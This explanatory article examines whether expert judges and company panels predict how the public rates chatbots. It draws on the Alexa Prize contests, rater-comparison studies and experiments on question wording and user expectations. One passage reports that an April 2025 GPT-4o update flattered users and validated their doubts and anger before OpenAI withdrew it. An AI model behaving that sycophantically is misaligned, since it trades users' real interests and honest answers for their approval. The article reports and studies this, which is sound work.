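# How well expert judges and in-house panels predict the public's ratings of chatbots

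## What is compared when experts and the public rate a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, in writing or aloud. Its developers need to know how good the conversations are, but open-ended chat has no single correct reply. If a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of Barack Obama, for example, hundreds of different replies would be reasonable (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018, *Conversational AI*). Automatic measures, such as counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer, correlate only weakly with human judgment (Finch and Choi, 2020, *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*). So developers ask people to rate the conversations.

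Developers usually care most about the opinions of the people who will use their product, but their own employees and specialists are easier to ask. The best-known comparison of employees' and the public's ratings comes from the 2017 Alexa Prize, a contest in which universities built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon employees ranked the 15 chatbots in almost the same order as the public did, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 is a perfect match), but scored them 20% lower. Their ratings were therefore a better guide to how the public would rank the chatbots than to the scores the public would give.

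### Why a company asks its own people first

Amazon opened the 2018 contest to a group of employees on April 10 and to the public on May 16, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). It had also run an employees-only phase the year before, so that the teams could improve their chatbots before customers used them. Safety was part of the concern, since an insult from a prototype does less harm when an employee hears it. Developers commonly trained chatbots on internet forums and film subtitles, whose tone is often unfit for customers. Before the public launch, Amazon therefore gave the teams report cards that covered, among other things, how their chatbots handled profanity and controversial remarks.

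Companies also use in-house panels for secrecy. Anyone who tries an unreleased chatbot can describe it to a competitor, and a company has more control over its staff than over strangers.

Employees can be quick and cheap to use as judges because they are already on the payroll and a company can show them a new version the same day. Specialists are harder to find. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) paid chatbot developers 50 cents for each conversation they scored and crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) 60 cents. But they found only three developers, who scored 177 of the 400 conversations in a study that ran for months, while 32 crowd workers scored all 400.

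OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing in stages. Before launch, internal experts spend time with each new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". These experts are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, and they look for problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. After safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up and thumbs down, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

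A company that uses a panel to predict public ratings may want to know which of two versions people will prefer, or how much they will like the current one, for instance whether its average rating will be high enough for release. Or it may want to know which conversations will annoy people, so that engineers can fix them. A panel can be good at predicting one of these and poor at predicting another.

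### Who the raters are

An *expert judge* is a rater whom the evaluators choose for their knowledge of chatbots or of the subject under discussion. An *in-house panel* is a group of raters, expert or not, from the organisation running the evaluation. *Public users* are people outside that organisation who use the chatbot for their own purposes and rate it.

Expert judges are not necessarily in-house judges, or vice versa. More than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered to judge the 2017 contest, but an accountant at Amazon, for example, may know no more about dialogue systems than the average customer does. The three developers whom Finch and colleagues recruited were experts but outsiders, because they worked on a university chatbot and had built none of the four being tested. OpenAI's model designers are both experts and insiders, which makes it hard to tell whether their opinions come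 from their knowledge or from working at OpenAI.

The word "expert" also covers very different kinds of people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used 58 "expert-level" raters, mostly graduate students, and counted them as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. In *VisionArena* (2024), a study of chatbots that answer questions about images, the experts were four PhD students. Finch and Choi used one expert, a co-author with over three years in dialogue research. Each choice is defensible, but a result about one kind of expert may not hold for a different kind, such as doctors judging medical advice.

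Members of the public also differ in what they want from a chatbot and how much they have used it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that a single default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018), Alexa users who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice gave average ratings of 2.8 stars, compared with 3.0 for all users. Most academic studies rely on paid crowd workers and students, who are laypeople but not public users in the strict sense, because they talk to the chatbot at a researcher's request.

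### What a rater does

Most evaluations use one of two formats. In the first, the rater gives a score, typically from 1 to 5. At the end of a chat, Alexa asked people to rate how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again, from one to five stars. Scores are easy to average, but people use the scale differently. Venkatesh and colleagues note that one user might give five stars because the chatbot was funny while another found it ignorant. The standard deviation of the Alexa ratings was 1.5 stars, which is large for a scale of one to five. Scales also differ between studies. Finch and Choi found nine papers that rated the fluency of replies, using scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

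The other format is a choice between two answers. The most familiar example is Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

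To turn such votes into a ranking, analysts often fit a Bradley–Terry model, as *VisionArena* does for both its public and its expert votes. The model gives every chatbot a strength *s* and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every chatbot's strength doesn't change any predicted vote. A panel that thinks less of every chatbot than the public does can therefore still cast exactly the same votes. Choices between answers can show whether two groups rank the chatbots in the same order, but finding out which group is harsher requires scores, because the only vote that gives any information about harshness is "both are bad".

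Scores, by contrast, can hide people's preferences. In five user studies, Venkatesh and colleagues asked people to rate three chatbots from 1 to 5, and found that people who gave several the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

Raters also differ in whether they took part in the conversation they rate. Finch and Choi call it interactive evaluation when raters held the conversation themselves, and static evaluation when they only read all or part of it. Other researchers call these first-party and third-party ratings. Static evaluation is cheaper and lets several people rate the same conversation. It was long the norm. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used static evaluation and two used interactive. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) report that researchers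 increasingly rely on readers, human or machine, because the method scales, but doubt that a single reader's judgment is worth much.

Someone who reads a conversation has to guess how the user felt. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues had crowd workers chat with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and rate the experience. Three other workers then read each of 96 of these conversations and rated it as if they had been the user. The users' and readers' ratings of how much the user liked the conversation correlated at only 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for those about factual topics. One user, who described a surprise party for a fiftieth birthday, gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 for matching the user's own style of speaking, while the three readers gave it 2, 2 and 4. Some of this mismatch is noise, since the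 readers did not agree much with one another either.

Employees and customers can each rate a chatbot either by chatting with it or by reading its conversations. If a study has its experts read while its public users chat, any difference between their ratings could come from which group they belong to or from whether they read or chatted.

### Order, average and single conversation

In an example with invented numbers, public users and an in-house panel both score three chatbots from 1 to 5 over many conversations.

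| Chatbot | Public's mean | Panel's mean | Panel minus public | Public's rank | Panel's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Birch | 3.5 | 2.8 | −0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Cedar | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 3.5 | 2.8 | −0.7 | | |

The panel and the public ranked the chatbots in the same order. Their rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, is therefore 1. A company that wanted to know which chatbot to choose could have asked the panel instead of the public.

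The panel's average score is 0.7 stars, or 20%, lower than the public's. A systematic difference between two groups' mean ratings of the same chatbots is a *rating bias*. Suppose the company releases any chatbot the public would rate at 3.5 or more. Ash and Birch both qualify. But if managers treat the panel's scores as the public's, they will release nothing, because the panel's highest-rated chatbot scored only 3.2. This error is the *calibration gap*, which is 0.8 stars for Ash and 0.7 for Birch.

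A panel can do well on one of these quantities and badly on the other. For example, a different panel might give Ash 3.0, Birch 3.5 and Cedar 4.0. Its overall mean would be 3.5, the same as the public's, so it would have no rating bias. But it would rank the chatbots in the reverse order, and its score for Ash would be a full star away from the public's.

Comparing order or average scores measures *system-level agreement*, which is how similarly two groups order or score whole chatbots after averaging over many conversations. The table does not show *conversation-level agreement*, which is how similarly they rate the same individual conversation or answer. Suppose five users gave their conversations with Ash 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and panel members who read the same conversations gave them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The means are 4.0 and 3.2, as in the table. But the panel tended to give lower marks to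 the conversations that users rated higher, so an engineer who used the panel's marks to decide which conversations to fix would choose the wrong ones.

Two groups of raters often agree more closely on chatbots' average scores than on single conversations. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) took conversations with four chatbots that the users themselves had rated, and had other people read and rate them. The two groups' average scores for the chatbots correlated at 0.97, but their ratings of single conversations correlated at only 0.32. One person's rating of one conversation depends a good deal on that person's taste and mood, and much of this effect cancels out in an average over hundreds. The 0.97 should also be read with some care, because the correlation was 0.61 when Svikhnushina and Pu compared the order of the averages instead of their values. With only four chatbots,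 a correlation of 0.61 could be chance.

### Neither group is right by definition

Here, "bias" is a neutral term for the difference between the panel's ratings and the public's. If the panel scores 0.7 stars lower than the public, either group could have the better judgment, depending on what the evaluation is for.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes quality, such as accuracy and fluency, from preference, such as enjoyment and satisfaction. A reader may dislike a certain kind of story and still think a particular one is well written. If a company wants to know whether people enjoy talking to its chatbot, the public's rating is the target, and the panel's is at best an estimate of it. If it wants to know whether the chatbot's advice on drug doses is correct, a pharmacist's opinion should outweigh customers' ratings, however many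 there are.

Many decisions about chatbots involve both expert judgement and users' ratings. In April 2025, users in an OpenAI A/B test seemed to like a new version of GPT-4o, while some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. The testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI thought it should. Nobody had asked them to predict the users' ratings, so their disagreement with the users was not a failed prediction.

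## The 2017 Alexa Prize comparison of Amazon employees and the public

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest for universities, in September 2016. By May 8, 2017, 15 teams had chatbots ready to talk to the public about subjects such as sport, politics and films. Amazon needed to choose finalists and did not set out to study in-house panels. Ram and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported how the employees' ratings compared with the public's in two sentences of a long technical paper.

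### How the two groups rated the chatbots

A member of the public started a conversation by saying "Alexa, let's chat" to an Alexa device. After a short message about the contest, Amazon's software connected the person to one of the 15 chatbots at random. The chatbots all opened with the same greeting and did not reveal which team had built them, so a university's reputation could not affect its scores. The person could stop at any time. Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" (Amazon's word for a chatbot that makes social conversation), and the person gave a star rating aloud. Amazon had planned to collect whole numbers, but it began accepting fractions because many people gave answers like "three and a half".

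In the first weeks, Amazon sent more users to the chatbots with better ratings, so that fewer people would have a bad experience. During the semifinals, from July 1 to August 15, it split traffic equally among all 15 chatbots and checked the ratings by transcribing them by hand.

The employees followed almost the same procedure as the public. More than a thousand of them volunteered as judges. Like the public, they talked to randomly assigned chatbots without knowing whose they were, and gave a rating at the end. Both groups rated their own conversations, so the difference in their ratings cannot come from one group having only read transcripts.

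The correlation of 0.93 and the 20% difference in averages come from these ratings. If the 0.93 is a rank correlation, a typical chatbot's positions in the two lists differed by one or two places.

### How Amazon used the judges' scores

Amazon chose two of the three finalists purely on the public's average ratings, according to its *Announcing the 2017 Alexa Prize Finalists* (2017). They were Sounding Board, by students at the University of Washington, and Alquist, by a team at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Amazon picked the third, What's Up Bot from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, as a "wildcard", using the employees' ratings, measurements of the semifinal conversations and a review of the teams' technical papers by senior Alexa scientists.

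Ram and colleagues do not say how much each part counted, so the choice of What's Up Bot does not show which chatbot the employees liked best. A correlation of 0.93 also does not determine which chatbot should come third, because if several were close together, a difference of one or two places would be enough to change the finalist.

### What the design leaves open

The public rated how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, while the judges rated how coherent and engaging the conversation was. Someone might want to return to a chatbot that is funny but makes little sense, and still give it a low mark for coherence. The 20% difference could therefore come from the different questions as well as the different people. Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) write at one point in *Alexa Prize* that users also rated coherence and engagement. This is probably a slip, because earlier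 in the same article they quote the question about speaking with the chatbot again, as do Ram and colleagues.

Ram and colleagues also leave out most of the statistics needed to check the result. They do not name the type of correlation or give a confidence interval for it, which would be fairly wide with only 15 chatbots. They omit the scores for individual chatbots, which would show whether the judges marked every chatbot down by a similar amount or were especially hard on a few.

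The number of conversations the judges rated is also missing. If a thousand judges had held one conversation each, every chatbot would have received about 67 ratings. If those ratings varied as much as the public's, with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, each chatbot's average would have a standard error of about 0.18 stars. That is small enough to separate good chatbots from bad ones, but too large to rank two similar ones reliably.

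Timing could also explain part of the difference. The teams kept improving their chatbots throughout the contest, and Venkatesh and colleagues report that the public's average rating rose from 2.76 to 3.16 before the finals. Ram and colleagues do not say when the judges' conversations took place. If most of them took place earlier than the public's, the judges were rating worse chatbots and would have given lower scores even if they had the same tastes as the public.

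Neither group was a random sample. The judges were volunteers, and rating was optional for the public. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), which used data from the contest, reports that only some users gave a rating. The public's average therefore covers only those users, and people who gave up on a chatbot in irritation may have been more likely to skip the rating, or more eager to complain.

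Finally, university teams, not Amazon, wrote the software that decided what the chatbots said, although Amazon supplied the speech recognition and the voice. The employees therefore had little reason to defend the chatbots. Employees who rate their own company's product might be more generous out of loyalty, or harsher because they know its faults, and the 2017 result does not show whether either happens. The result also applies to in-house panels rather than expert judges, since Ram and colleagues do not mention any test of the volunteers' knowledge.

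### The engagement evaluators

A companion paper by the same Amazon team, *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, has more numbers. In it, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues looked for measurements that could stand in for users' ratings. They first presented the paper in 2017 and later retitled it, but the figures are the same in both versions.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared the ratings of all Alexa users with those of two smaller groups. The first was frequent users, who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice. The second was more than 2,000 "engagement evaluators", whom Amazon recruited to rate how engaging conversations were. The evaluators scored over 10,000 conversations, about five each. Venkatesh and colleagues describe the evaluators as Alexa users and do not mention employees.

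| Raters | What they rated | Average rating | Correlation with all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Alexa users | Speaking with the chatbot again | 3.0 | |
| Frequent users | Speaking with the chatbot again | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Engagement evaluators | Engagement | 2.4 | 0.93 or 0.90 |
| Employee judges (Ram and colleagues) | Coherence and engagement | 20% below the public's | 0.93 |

Venkatesh and colleagues report the evaluators' correlation with the public as 0.93 in their table of results and 0.90 in their text. They do not explain the mismatch, which appears in both versions of the paper. Either figure means that the evaluators and the public largely agreed on which chatbots were better.

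In the same table, Venkatesh and colleagues marked the correlations that failed a 5% significance test, but they left 0.40 and 0.42 unmarked. With 15 chatbots, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to pass the usual two-sided test. Either some of the marks are wrong or the team calculated its correlations from something other than 15 pairs of averages, such as weekly scores. If the team used other data, the 0.93 in this table would measure something slightly different from the figure that Ram and colleagues report.

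The frequent users' ratings correlated with those of all users at 0.93, no more closely than the evaluators' did. Yet the frequent users came from the public, answered the same question as other users, and had their own ratings counted in the average for all users. A panel could therefore hardly be expected to predict the public's ratings much better than the evaluators did.

Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the evaluators gave lower scores because they were scrutinising the chatbots for engagement instead of rating the whole experience. Familiarity with the chatbots may also have lowered their scores. Frequent users, who had no special instructions, gave scores 0.2 stars lower than all users did, and most evaluators must also have talked to several chatbots. If familiarity had the same effect on the evaluators, it would account for a third of the 0.6-star difference between them and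 the public. Some of the rest could be due to timing, because the evaluators' average covers only one month.

Both groups probably agreed on the order because the chatbots' faults were so obvious. Trained analysts reviewed hundreds of thousands of exchanges and counted the replies that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. During the semifinals, these made up 20.8% to 28.6% of all replies. A chatbot's error rate had a correlation of −0.88 with the public's rating and −0.82 with the evaluators' rating. Longer conversations also tended to get higher ratings from both groups. People with different tastes can agree on which chatbots are worst when one reply in four is wrong, but they may find it harder to agree about current chatbots, which make fewer such mistakes and differ more in style.

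The panel also predicted the public's ratings better than the formula Amazon devised to rank the chatbots. The formula combined ten measurements, including error rate, conversation length and range of topics, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.66 with the public's ratings. The error rate alone predicted the ratings better than the formula, but measuring it took a lot of expert labour.

### One panel or two?

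The employee judges and the engagement evaluators may be the same people. Both groups rated the same chatbots in the same contest, and both gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.93 with the public's and were 20% lower. The two papers that describe these groups also have eight authors in common.

The engagement evaluators may overlap with the Alexa Prize judges. When Khatri and colleagues summarise how Amazon's measurements correlated with people's ratings, they list three groups: users, frequent users and "Alexa Prize judges". The table in the companion paper has the same first two groups, but its third is the engagement evaluators. An employee can also be an Alexa user, and many Amazon employees presumably own an Alexa device.

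There is also good evidence that the judges and the engagement evaluators were separate groups. Ram and colleagues mention both in the same section of their paper. They describe the judges as employees who rated coherence and engagement, and the engagement evaluators as a set of Alexa users who rated engagement. They report over a thousand judges, while Venkatesh and colleagues recruited over 2,000 evaluators. Ram and colleagues would be unlikely to describe 2,000 employees as "over a thousand".

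On balance, the explicit descriptions deserve more weight than the matching numbers, but the published papers cannot settle the question. Settling it would require each group's scores for each chatbot, or at least the dates of the ratings and how Amazon recruited each group.

Whether there were one or two panels affects how to interpret the 20%. If there were two, ordinary customers given similar instructions were as harsh as employees, which would suggest that the instructions lowered the scores and working for Amazon made little difference. If there was only one, either the instructions or working for Amazon could explain the lower scores, and the two papers are one piece of evidence. Until we know, it is safer not to count the second 0.93 as a replication of the first.

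### The low agreement was among users

Venkatesh and colleagues also report low agreement among users, in a passage that is easy to misread. They had trained a model on 60,000 conversations to predict users' ratings, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at only about 0.35. To explain why the task was hard, they note that "inter-user agreement" was quite low. The later version of the paper makes the meaning clearer by adding the example of a chatbot that one user finds funny and another finds ignorant.

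Neither version of the paper explicitly compares employees with users, so citing it for low agreement between them is a misreading. The groups it does compare agreed closely. Groups' average ratings can agree closely even when individual users' ratings differ widely.

### Judges in the finals

Amazon used a different kind of judge to pick the winners of the 2017 final. It invited talk show hosts, authors, AI experts and others whom Khatri and colleagues call professional judges "well versed in conversation". Some of them talked to the chatbots while the others listened and gave scores. They were experts by Amazon's definition, and they came from outside the company. Amazon's *University of Washington Students Win Inaugural Alexa Prize* calls the panel independent.

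Accounts of the panel's size differ. Khatri and colleagues report that five people gave scores. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports three, who listened while three other people each held two conversations with every finalist. By the second account, each finalist's result was based on 18 scores from six conversations. The public gave hundreds of thousands of ratings over the whole contest.

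Sounding Board won with an average of 3.17, Alquist came second and What's Up Bot third. The judges therefore ranked the two chatbots that had qualified through the public's ratings above the wildcard. This is weak evidence that experts and the public rank chatbots alike, since a random order would put the wildcard last one time in three. Amazon did not announce which of the top two the public had preferred, and the teams had over two months after the semifinals to change their chatbots.

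The judges also seem to have been stricter than the public. According to Khatri and colleagues, the three finalists went into the final with an average user rating of 3.48, which is higher than the judges' score for the winner. But the judges heard much longer conversations, which give a chatbot more time to repeat itself or lose track of the topic. Sounding Board's conversations averaged 10 minutes and 22 seconds in the final, while half of the public's conversations with the finalists had ended within two minutes.

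In 2018 Amazon chose the finalists based on customers' ratings. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* describes the final, in which one person talked to the chatbot while three judges listened, and the conversation ended when two of the judges wanted it to stop. Gunrock, from the University of California, Davis, won with an average of 3.1. Users' ratings had by then reached an average of 3.61, so the judges again appear to have given lower scores, though the same reservations about the setting apply.

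The clearest sign that judges and customers ranked the chatbots differently comes from the 2020 contest. Amazon's *Announcing the Alexa Prize SGC3 Finalist Teams* reports that Alquist, Emora and Gunrock had the highest customer ratings in the semifinals, and that Amazon added two wildcard finalists. Emora won the final. Chirpy Cardinal came second, according to its makers at Stanford NLP. It was not among the customers' top three, so it must have been a wildcard, and the judges placed it ahead of Alquist and Gunrock, which customers had rated higher.

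This reversal is less striking than it looks, partly because the chatbots changed between the end of the semifinals in late April and the final in mid-July. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues also report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* that in one week in early June, users' average ratings of the five finalists ranged only from 3.56 to 3.73 stars. With a gap that small, a handful of judges could easily put the finalists in a different order by chance. In 2017 the judges and the public ranked all 15 chatbots, whose quality varied much more.

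*Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues, does not report the final judges' scores for the 2021 contest, but it does give outside raters' scores for 930 of the public's conversations. The raters' average was 2.84, 16% lower than the users' own average of 3.37. The raters were not Amazon employees and had not held the conversations themselves, so a group can rate more harshly than users even when its members don't work for the company.

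According to Amazon Science's *SocialBot Grand Challenge 2022*, the universities' ultimate goal in the fifth contest was an average rating of at least 4.0 from a panel of judges, who also had to find that at least two-thirds of the final conversations stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. Amazon had earlier described the goal as a rating of 4 from the people talking to the chatbot. If judges still scored lower than customers, as they seem to have done in 2017 and 2018, a 4 from the judges would be harder to earn.

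## Setting up a fair comparison of the two groups

Amazon's employees and its customers answered different questions and may have used the chatbots in different months, so nobody can tell how much of the 20% gap came from the people themselves. To find the cause of a gap, a study has to change one factor at a time, or change several in a pattern that lets an analyst separate their effects. The most likely causes are the raters' expertise, whether they work for the chatbot's maker, whether they held the conversation or only read it, how the question was worded, what they expected of the chatbot, how much they had used chatbots before, and which of them choose to leave a rating.

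### Expertise

The fullest evidence on expertise comes from Finch and colleagues, who had four groups of raters judge the same 400 conversations. Students had held these 30-turn conversations with four chatbots: Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora, the 2020 Alexa Prize winner. All the raters were native English speakers and received the same instructions.

| Group | People | Part in the conversation | Conversations scored | Pairs compared |
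|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chatted | 46 | Held it | 400 | 200 |
| Outside students | 8 | Read it | 228 | 193 |
| Crowd workers | 32 | Read it | 400 | 192 |
| Chatbot developers | 3 | Read it | 177 | 72 |

The raters scored conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including grammar, consistency, engagingness and overall quality. They also compared conversations in pairs and chose the better one on each quality.

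Finch and colleagues wanted to know whether the groups would reach the same conclusions about which chatbots were better and by how much. One group can be more generous than another and still find the same gaps between chatbots, so they compared the gaps, using a measure called Cohen's *d*:

d = (mean of one chatbot − mean of the other) / standard deviation of the ratings

If one group gives two chatbots average ratings of 3.0 and 3.5, another gives them 4.0 and 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0 in each group, *d* is 0.5 for both groups. For the paired choices, Finch and colleagues used a similar measure, Cohen's *h*, which compares proportions of wins. They then averaged the absolute differences between two groups' effect sizes across the six possible pairs of the four chatbots. An average of zero would mean that the two groups had the same effect size for every pair.

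On the 1-to-5 scores, the two groups of students and the crowd workers rarely differed by more than 0.2. This is close to what chance would produce: two groups with identical tastes and independent errors would differ by about 0.16 if each scored 100 conversations per chatbot. The developers differed from the other groups by more than 0.4 on many qualities. They had fewer conversations, so chance would account for about 0.2 of that.

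The groups differed more when they chose between two conversations than when they scored them. Finch and colleagues do not explain why, but the format may be the reason. A rater who slightly prefers one conversation can give both a 4, whereas a paired choice counts that slight preference as a full win. Two groups that weigh warmth and accuracy a little differently might then give nearly identical scores and still choose opposite winners. Raters could declare a tie, which would have reduced this effect but probably not removed it. If this is right, scores differ less between the groups partly because they hide small preferences. Finch and colleagues recommend scores for their stability, but a company choosing between two similar versions may need to know those small preferences.

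The developers also found larger gaps between the chatbots than any other group did. Finch and colleagues suggest that where the developers disagreed with other raters, they gave more extreme scores. Experts may well notice faults that other people miss. But *d* also rises when ratings vary less, because it is the gap divided by the standard deviation. A half-point gap gives a *d* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1.0, and 0.63 if it is 0.8. The developers agreed with one another more than other raters did. On overall quality, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.61, compared with 0.46 among the outside students and 0.29 among the crowd workers.

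Some of that uniformity could come from having only three people. A larger group brings in more personal standards, and these differences can outweigh everything else that affects the ratings. When Müller and colleagues had 124 crowd workers rate conversations about films, the reliability of a single rating was zero for 17 of 18 qualities because some workers were consistently stricter than others. Adjusting for each worker's strictness raised it to as much as 0.30.

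Three developers from one university project are too few to represent developers in general. They may have picked up the same standards from working together, and replacing one of them could have changed the result noticeably. Their agreement of 0.61 comes from only 25 conversations that two of them scored. Although the study is decent evidence that these three developers found larger gaps, it is weak evidence that experts usually do.

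Still, on the overall quality of single conversations, the developers' scores agreed more with the other groups' scores (alpha of 0.33 to 0.51) than those groups' scores did with one another (0.23 to 0.28). Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict laypeople's ratings of a chatbot. That seems right for a company that wants to know how big a difference users will notice between two versions. It is less clearly right for a company that only wants to know which version users will prefer, because exaggerating every gap would leave the order unchanged.

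### Employment by the maker

The three developers didn't work for the maker, so their scores reflect expertise without any effect of employment there. There is very little evidence on whether loyalty or knowledge of the faults affects employees' scores more.

*Do We Need Explainable AI in Companies?* (2022) reports a survey in which employees who liked AI in general also gave higher ratings to the AI their own company used. Liking AI may have raised their ratings, or a good tool at work may have improved their opinion of AI. The survey covered companies that use AI, not makers of chatbots. If people who work for chatbot makers like AI more than most people do, we would expect them to give generous ratings based on this result. Amazon's employees gave lower ratings than the public, so either enthusiasm had little effect or something else outweighed it.

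### Holding the conversation or reading it

Finch and colleagues' two groups of students allow a fairly good comparison of chatting and reading, because both came from the same university and answered the same questions. The groups found similar gaps between the chatbots on the 1-to-5 scores, but their agreement on the overall quality of single conversations was low, with an alpha of only 0.28. The eight readers may also have been unusual students, since several recruitment drives attracted little interest, probably because reading other people's chats is less interesting than chatting.

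The closest match in the study was between the outside students' and the crowd workers' ratings of consistency. Both groups had only read the conversations. Finch and colleagues suspect that readers judge qualities like consistency more alike because they have no emotional stake in the conversation. The person chatting may enjoy the conversation too much to notice a contradiction that a reader could catch.

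People who only read a conversation are at a disadvantage in judging whether the user got what they wanted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for a user played by another AI. Two people rated the agents' work on 22 tasks. Their ratings agreed better with those of an AI judge outside the conversation (0.52 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with those of the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44). Yet the simulated user, which had the full description of the user's needs, was better at telling successful work from failures. Human users may not behave like simulated ones, but they also know things about their own needs that never appear in the transcript.

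People may rate their own chatbot conversations differently when they reread them. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, one participant reread their conversation weeks later and gave a different rating for how well the chatbot's replies fitted. This is a single case, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between users and readers would remain even if the same person gave both ratings.

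In many studies, the judges differ from the users both in having expertise and in reading the conversations rather than taking part in them. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, had 31 people talk to five health-coaching chatbots and rate the conversations. Three professional health coaches then read all 155 transcripts and answered the same 19 questions. Agreement between coaches and users was 0.52 on usability but only 0.25 on motivational technique. Asking both groups the same questions was a good decision, but having lay people read the transcripts too would have helped to separate the effect of expertise from that of reading.

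### The wording of the question

Changing a single word in a question may affect how often judges agree on the answer. To find good questions for comparing chatbots, Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, showed crowd workers two conversations, one between two people and one between a person and a weak, repetitive chatbot. When asked "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?", 81.5% of the workers agreed on the answer, compared with 69.6% when asked which was more boring. The best of the four wordings tested reached 86.7%. Each question had only about 20 answers, so the gap between the best and worst wordings amounts to three or four people, and all the answers concerned a single pair of conversations.

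*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) shows the effect of asking about different qualities in a much larger sample. In this project, called HUMAINE, 23,404 people compared 28 language models. Each person talked to two unnamed models at once and then chose between them on several qualities. Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and getting the task done, but eighth for communication style. The question also affected how often people had a preference. They declared a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner and 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. A company that asked its staff about safety and the public for an overall winner would therefore find a large difference between the two groups even if their opinions were identical.

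People sometimes answer different questions in much the same way, though. Müller and colleagues found that readers' scores for satisfaction, trust and intention to use a system again rose and fell together, as if each reader had formed one general opinion and repeated it. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It could have kept the Alexa rankings similar despite the different questions. The averages could still have differed, because people may apply a stricter standard to "coherent" than to "worth talking to again".

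The order and format of questions also matter, according to *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which treats such choices as part of the measuring instrument. Both groups should therefore answer the same question, on the same scale, at the same point in the conversation.

### What people expect of the chatbot

Employees and customers often hear different things about a chatbot before they use it. An employee may know that colleagues consider the new version the best yet, while a customer may have read that it is a disappointment. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this information matters by giving people false descriptions.

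Researchers recruited 162 paid participants in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of three GPT models from OpenAI or three Claude models from Anthropic. Before starting, each participant read a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a better model than the one they would use, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest read about a worse one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job, and invent funny acronyms.

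The descriptions changed people's first impressions. Before using the model, participants who had read an inflated description rated its expected usefulness and ease of use at an average of 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 among those who had read an unflattering one. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. Using the models narrowed the gap between the groups, but Morabito and colleagues report that it did not close. They publish the averages from before use but not after, so it is hard to tell how much a false description would affect a rating at the end of a conversation.

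The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, those who expected a better model sent more and shorter messages, and their final acronyms were closer to the model's own wording. Those who expected a worse model more often built on its suggestions. A panel whose expectations differ from the public's may therefore have different conversations with a chatbot, as well as judge it by different standards.

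The quality of the finished work did not detectably change. Better models helped people produce better work regardless of the description. GPT-5 graded the work. Its scores did not match human raters' scores very well, but they matched about as well as the human raters' scores matched one another.

Morabito and colleagues found that changes in people's impressions of a model were unrelated to the quality of their work but closely related to whether the model had met their expectations. They conclude that users rate their expectations at least as much as the model itself, but the results do not quite establish this. Saying that a model exceeded your expectations is nearly the same as saying that your opinion of it went up. Also, even if changes in impressions are unrelated to quality, the final impressions could still depend on it.

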